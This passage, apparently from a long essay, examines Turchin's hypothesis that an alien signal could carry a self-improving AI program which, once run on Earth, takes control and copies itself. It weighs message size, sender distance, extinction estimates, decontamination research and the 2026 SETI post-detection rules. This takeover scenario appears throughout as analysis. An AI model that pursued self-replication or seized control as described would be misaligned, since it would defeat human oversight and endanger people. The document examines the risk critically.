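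The computer can be simple because, as Turing showed, one machine can do the work of any other. Turchin, in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, notes that a basic design needs only six commands and a few dozen transistors or logic elements, and that people have built one from Lego. The receivers probably wouldn't have to build it, because any modern computer can imitate it.

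The program also has to be small enough to send. In an earlier draft, Turchin puts the smallest self-improving AI at around a gigabyte, but then suggests that 10 megabytes might be enough for the whole message. At one bit per second, 10 megabytes would take two and a half years to send and a gigabyte about 250 years. Turchin bases these guesses on the human genome, which takes up about a gigabyte, of which perhaps 3 per cent concerns the brain, and on a chess program of 111 lines that can beat most people.

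The chess program is a poor guide because it can only play chess. Modern language models are far larger. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, or 350 gigabytes at two bytes each, and would take almost 90,000 years to send at one bit per second. Turchin answers that the message needs to contain only the part that learns, which can pick up the rest on Earth. The genome is some evidence for this, because it specifies a brain without containing what the brain will later know. But nobody knows how small such a program can be, and Turchin accepts that people won't find out until they write one.

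Critics have also doubted that a sender could tailor any message, let alone a harmful one, to receivers it knows nothing about. On LessWrong, one of Turchin's readers asked for a way to encode a picture without relying on conventions such as reading from left to right. Another replied with a short, unexplained message made up entirely of flashes in two colours. It started with counting and went on to arithmetic, and a third reader understood enough of it to find two typing errors. So readers can learn a message's notation from the message itself, at least to some extent, though here the writer and the reader had both learnt arithmetic from other humans.

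Like Leech's figures, the objection is weaker against a blueprint than against a virus. The bait doesn't require much knowledge of the receivers either. Turchin suggests offers of medicine and energy, power over rivals, protection from an enemy, or a connection to a galactic library, and most species with radio telescopes would probably want at least one. The sender doesn't need every species to accept, and Turchin compares it to a fraudster who is happy if one person in a hundred pays.

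Once the program is running, though, it has to achieve something on a planet its makers have never seen. It would need to learn the local languages, technology and politics, and the less it knows on arrival, the more computing power and data its hosts have to give it.

### Senders at the right distance

The senders have to be near enough to transmit a large message but too far away to come in person. The distance that is too far depends on how fast they can travel. If their ships fly at 80 per cent of the speed of light, by the time a signal has reached a given distance in every direction, the ships have covered 51 per cent of the same volume of space. At 99 per cent of the speed of light they have covered 97 per cent, so a signal reaches very little space that the ships have not.

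Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI whose ideas Turchin draws on, objected on LessWrong that such an advanced AI should already be spreading at close to the speed of light, so people would see its probes before they received any message. Turchin replied that nobody knows how fast interstellar travel can be, and that the objection, if correct, would make all of SETI pointless, because the aliens would arrive with their signals.

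That reply is fair, but it doesn't address a related point by another LessWrong user, gwern. A probe can use any planet, whereas a message works only on a planet whose inhabitants have radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of their own. Turchin thinks this stage lasts a few decades. A sender could use both methods and gain a few extra worlds through the message, but the message would also warn older civilisations that the probes were coming.

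Turchin concludes that the attack makes most sense between galaxies, at distances of roughly 100,000 to a billion light years. The Eaglets, at six thousand light years, would be too close. A sender in another galaxy would need an enormous transmitter, and Turchin imagines one that dims selected stars across its galaxy to draw a picture. With a billion stars and one bit per star, the picture would hold 125 megabytes. But the sender would first have to send probes to all those stars, so it would already be good at this kind of travel, and Turchin's argument depends on such travel being difficult.

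### Why harmful messages might be common

Turchin argues that most alien messages might be dangerous even if almost every civilisation is harmless. People on Earth spend less than a million dollars on sending messages to aliens, about a hundred-millionth of their resources. An AI whose goal is to copy itself would devote perhaps a tenth or more of its resources to sending messages, as living things do to reproduction. A planet taken over by such an AI would therefore transmit about ten million times as much as a harmless one. If a galaxy contained ten million harmless civilisations and one such planet, a message would be equally likely to come from either kind.

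Natural selection would add to the effect. Messages that persuaded more species to run them would produce more transmitters, so the most common message would also tend to be the most persuasive. The original sender need not be hostile. Turchin suggests that the first program might have been a research project that was meant only to report home but changed as it was copied.

The ratio of ten million holds only if Earth's present budget is typical of all harmless civilisations. If those civilisations spent a thousandth of their resources on transmitting, the ratio would fall to a hundred. A species like the Eaglets, with a million years of records to preserve, might well spend that much.

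Astronomers have also found no sign of such signals. If self-copying messages spread as well as Turchin supposes, the sky should contain many strong ones, and Turchin admits that "nothing like this is happening". He infers that any civilisations capable of engineering on the scale of a galaxy are more than 10 to 100 million light years apart. The absence of signals makes it less likely that there are any messages to receive, but it does not affect the argument about what share of them would be harmful.

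### An extinction risk of 1 per cent

In the first version of the article, Turchin multiplied six guesses to estimate the chance that a SETI attack would cause human extinction in the twenty-first century:

| Step | Turchin's guess | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Other civilisations exist within radio range | 10% | 10% |
| An AI small enough to send is possible | 90% | 9% |
| Civilisations that would carry out the attack exist | 50% | 4.5% |
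| People find the signal while they are still vulnerable | 50% | 2.25% |
| Someone runs the program and loses control of it | 90% | 2.0% |
| The result is human extinction | 80% | 1.6% |

Turchin rounded the result to about 1 per cent and said it could be wrong by a factor of ten, but the guesses behind it are less certain than that. Elsewhere in the same article, Turchin supposes that no more than about one star in 10<sup>30</sup> gives rise to intelligent life. The observable universe has about 10<sup>23</sup> stars, so the chance of having any neighbours would be about one in ten million, and the final result would fall to less than one in fifty million. The 10 per cent used for the chance of having neighbours presumably allows for this view being wrong, but then the result depends mostly on how likely that is.

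The fourth guess is hard to defend. Turchin reasons that humanity is a typical civilisation and that the attack would be ineffective if it usually missed its targets. But the comparison with the fraudster was meant to show that the attack can be effective even if it misses most of them. An example in the later draft also counts against the guess. In it, a sender in the Andromeda Galaxy, two million light years away, has ships that travel at half the speed of light, so its signal would arrive two million years before the ships (Turchin says one million). The Earth is nearly five billion years old, so the chance that a species with radio telescopes would appear during those two million years is about one in 2,500.

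The fifth guess has better support because it depends on how people would behave and requires no assumption about aliens beyond the message itself. Turchin thinks the number of recipients is more dangerous than the bait. If tens of thousands of people had the program, somebody would run it out of curiosity. Governments would also suspect one another of running it in secret, and a government that promised not to run it would seem to be trying to keep the benefits for itself.

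Turchin has become less definite about the total risk. In the draft he keeps the 1 per cent but concedes that nobody can estimate the probabilities numerically. In the most recent version he gives no percentage and says the risk "may be regarded as minor", although the consequence could be extinction. In their broader survey, *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger call a SETI attack the most immediate risk from aliens. They mean that it could happen only in the short period before humanity has its own advanced AI, not that it is likely.

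The 1 per cent is also a forecast made before any signal has arrived. If astronomers had received a message of this kind, the first four steps would already have happened, and the last two would give a 72 per cent risk of extinction. If half of all messages containing programs were harmless, the risk from an unidentified one would still be 36 per cent. It is therefore consistent to think the danger too remote to justify switching off any telescopes and to refuse to run an alien program.

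Turchin sees one case for running an alien program. If humanity had only a 1 per cent chance of surviving without help, a program with a 50 per cent chance of saving it would be a good bet. But people would have to know both figures, and the sender would be the main source for the second.

### Reading the message anyway

A message could also do great good. In *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011) sorted the possible outcomes of contact into beneficial, neutral and harmful. The benefits include knowing that others exist, new mathematics, cures for disease and advice on avoiding catastrophes. They gave no probabilities, and warned that the long list of harmful outcomes did not mean that harm was likely.

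Baum and colleagues describe one harmful message that damages technology like a computer virus and another that leads people to build a dangerous device. In a third case, a generous sender explains its own biology to help humans avoid its diseases, and humans use the information to make a disease. The paper lists all three under unintentional harm, even though it attributes the virus and the device to a "malicious" broadcaster. It recommends "at least some care" in detecting and analysing signals.

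Hippke and Learned (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, asked how much care would be enough. They consider a simple picture fairly safe. An astronomer had composed a test message as a public challenge. Its 1.9 million bits encoded black and white pixels, and once people worked this out, they could print the picture and study it on paper. Such a picture could do harm only through its meaning. A threat to blow up the Sun, for example, might cause panic even if it were false.

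Longer messages need a computer to unpack or display them, and data is hard to separate from programs. Even TeX, which mathematicians use to typeset formulas, is a complete programming language. Hippke and Learned conclude that nobody can be certain a complex message is safe, and that the only way to avoid all risk is to destroy it. Destroying it would work only if a single group had received the message and it never repeated.

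The word "impossible" in their title means that no one can be certain a message is safe. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, and people can't be certain about most of the software they use every day either. They run it because they know roughly who wrote it and what happened to others who ran it, and they would know neither of these things about an alien program.

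Hippke and Learned nevertheless "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they believe the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. This is hard to reconcile with their statement that the technical risks are impossible to assess beforehand. The advice is easier to accept if reading means studying the text and pictures, and running a program is a separate decision. They make a similar distinction for messages from Earth, saying these should contain plain text, images or music in a simple format and never code. Turchin has also wondered whether Earth might become the source of a SETI attack once it has its own powerful AI.

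### Pluribus and the place of "Turing's Apples"

The idea reached a large audience through *Pluribus*, an Apple television series. In its opening scene, as Cooper describes it, astronomers in New Mexico pick up a repeating 78-second signal from a planetary system 600 light years away. The signal contains instructions for an RNA virus. Scientists make the virus, which escapes from the laboratory and joins all but thirteen people into a single mind.

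The objection about unknown receivers is strong here. Viruses are closely adapted to their hosts, and Cooper thinks an alien one probably wouldn't affect humans at all. Biology has no counterpart to Turing's universal machine that would let a sender design a virus for any species. Hoyle avoided the problem by having the computer find out what its builders were made of before it designed anything living.

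Michael Garrett of Jodrell Bank, vice-chair of the SETI committee of the International Academy of Astronautics, told Cooper in January 2026 that the concern was "legitimate". He also suggested that aliens might send a language model that would give people "huge insight into their world". Cooper compares the risk to crossing a road, which is safe enough for people who follow the rules. But drivers and pedestrians have had a century to learn those rules from accidents, while nobody has yet received an alien message to learn from.

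"Turing's Apples" has played only a small part in this debate. Paul Gilster's 2010 essay and Andrew Fraknoi's 2026 reading list include it, but Cooper and Turchin both use *A for Andromeda* as their main early example and don't mention Baxter. Baum and colleagues cite Baxter, but for a 2001 paper on the "planetarium hypothesis", the idea that aliens might surround the Earth with an artificial sky so that the universe looks empty.

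Baxter himself reportedly published a proposal for a "SETI metapolicy" in the journal *Acta Astronautica* in 2012, with the researcher John Elliott (not the John Elliot who co-wrote *A for Andromeda*).

### The rules of 2026

SETI researchers have had voluntary post-detection principles since 1989, when the International Academy of Astronautics adopted its first declaration. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (2025) lists a second version from 2010 and reports on a further revision at congresses in 2023 and 2024. The anthropologist Kathryn Denning led this revision with Garrett, Carol Oliver and Leslie Tennen. According to *What Happens After First Contact?* (Blue Marble Space and Lau, 2026), social media, deepfakes and searches that now go well beyond radio had made the old text outdated.

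The new version is now in place. Boyle (2026), in *SETI Panel Revises Recommendations for Dealing With 'Disclosure Day'*, reported on 6 June that the Academy's SETI committee had updated the declaration. The Russian newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026), in *Немедленно сообщить генсеку ООН* ("Inform the UN Secretary-General immediately"), reported that the Academy had approved the recommendations by the end of the month.

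Curl (2026) explained in *Scientists Unveil New Rules for Announcing Alien Contact* that researchers who confirm a detection must tell the public and the Secretary-General, and must not reply to the signal. Cooper (2026) also emphasised in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* that disclosure would follow soon after verification. In January, Garrett had told Cooper that the draft did not explicitly address the risk of a harmful message, but he thought its instructions on storing data securely would reduce the risk indirectly.

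Secure storage protects the recording from loss and tampering but does little to protect readers from any harm the message might do. The ban on replying keeps the sender from learning about Earth, but it would make no difference with a message like the Eaglets', whose sender isn't waiting for an answer.

Turchin wants stricter rules. Under them, discoverers would keep the signal's position secret and publish only part of its contents, and nobody would run a program or build a machine that the message described. A satellite would jam dangerous signals. The earlier draft also proposed capital punishment for people who downloaded a banned message and nuclear attacks on telescopes, but Turchin later dropped both proposals. He would prefer to postpone SETI until humanity has its own powerful AI to check messages, but doesn't expect researchers to agree.

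Secrecy would be hard to keep. Astronomers need a second observatory to verify a signal, and Turchin points out that a private dish one to three metres across could record a strong enough signal once its position and frequency were known. Secrecy might also start the race that Turchin fears, because governments that knew a message existed but couldn't read it would have good reason to suspect those that could. *Beyond The Beacon* (Cowing 2026) presents work on how states and companies might compete over a signal that carries information.

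The rule against running or building anything has fewer drawbacks. It allows publication of the whole message, so historians, linguists and mathematicians everywhere could study it. But the principles are voluntary, so a company or defence ministry that wanted to build the machine would not have to follow them.
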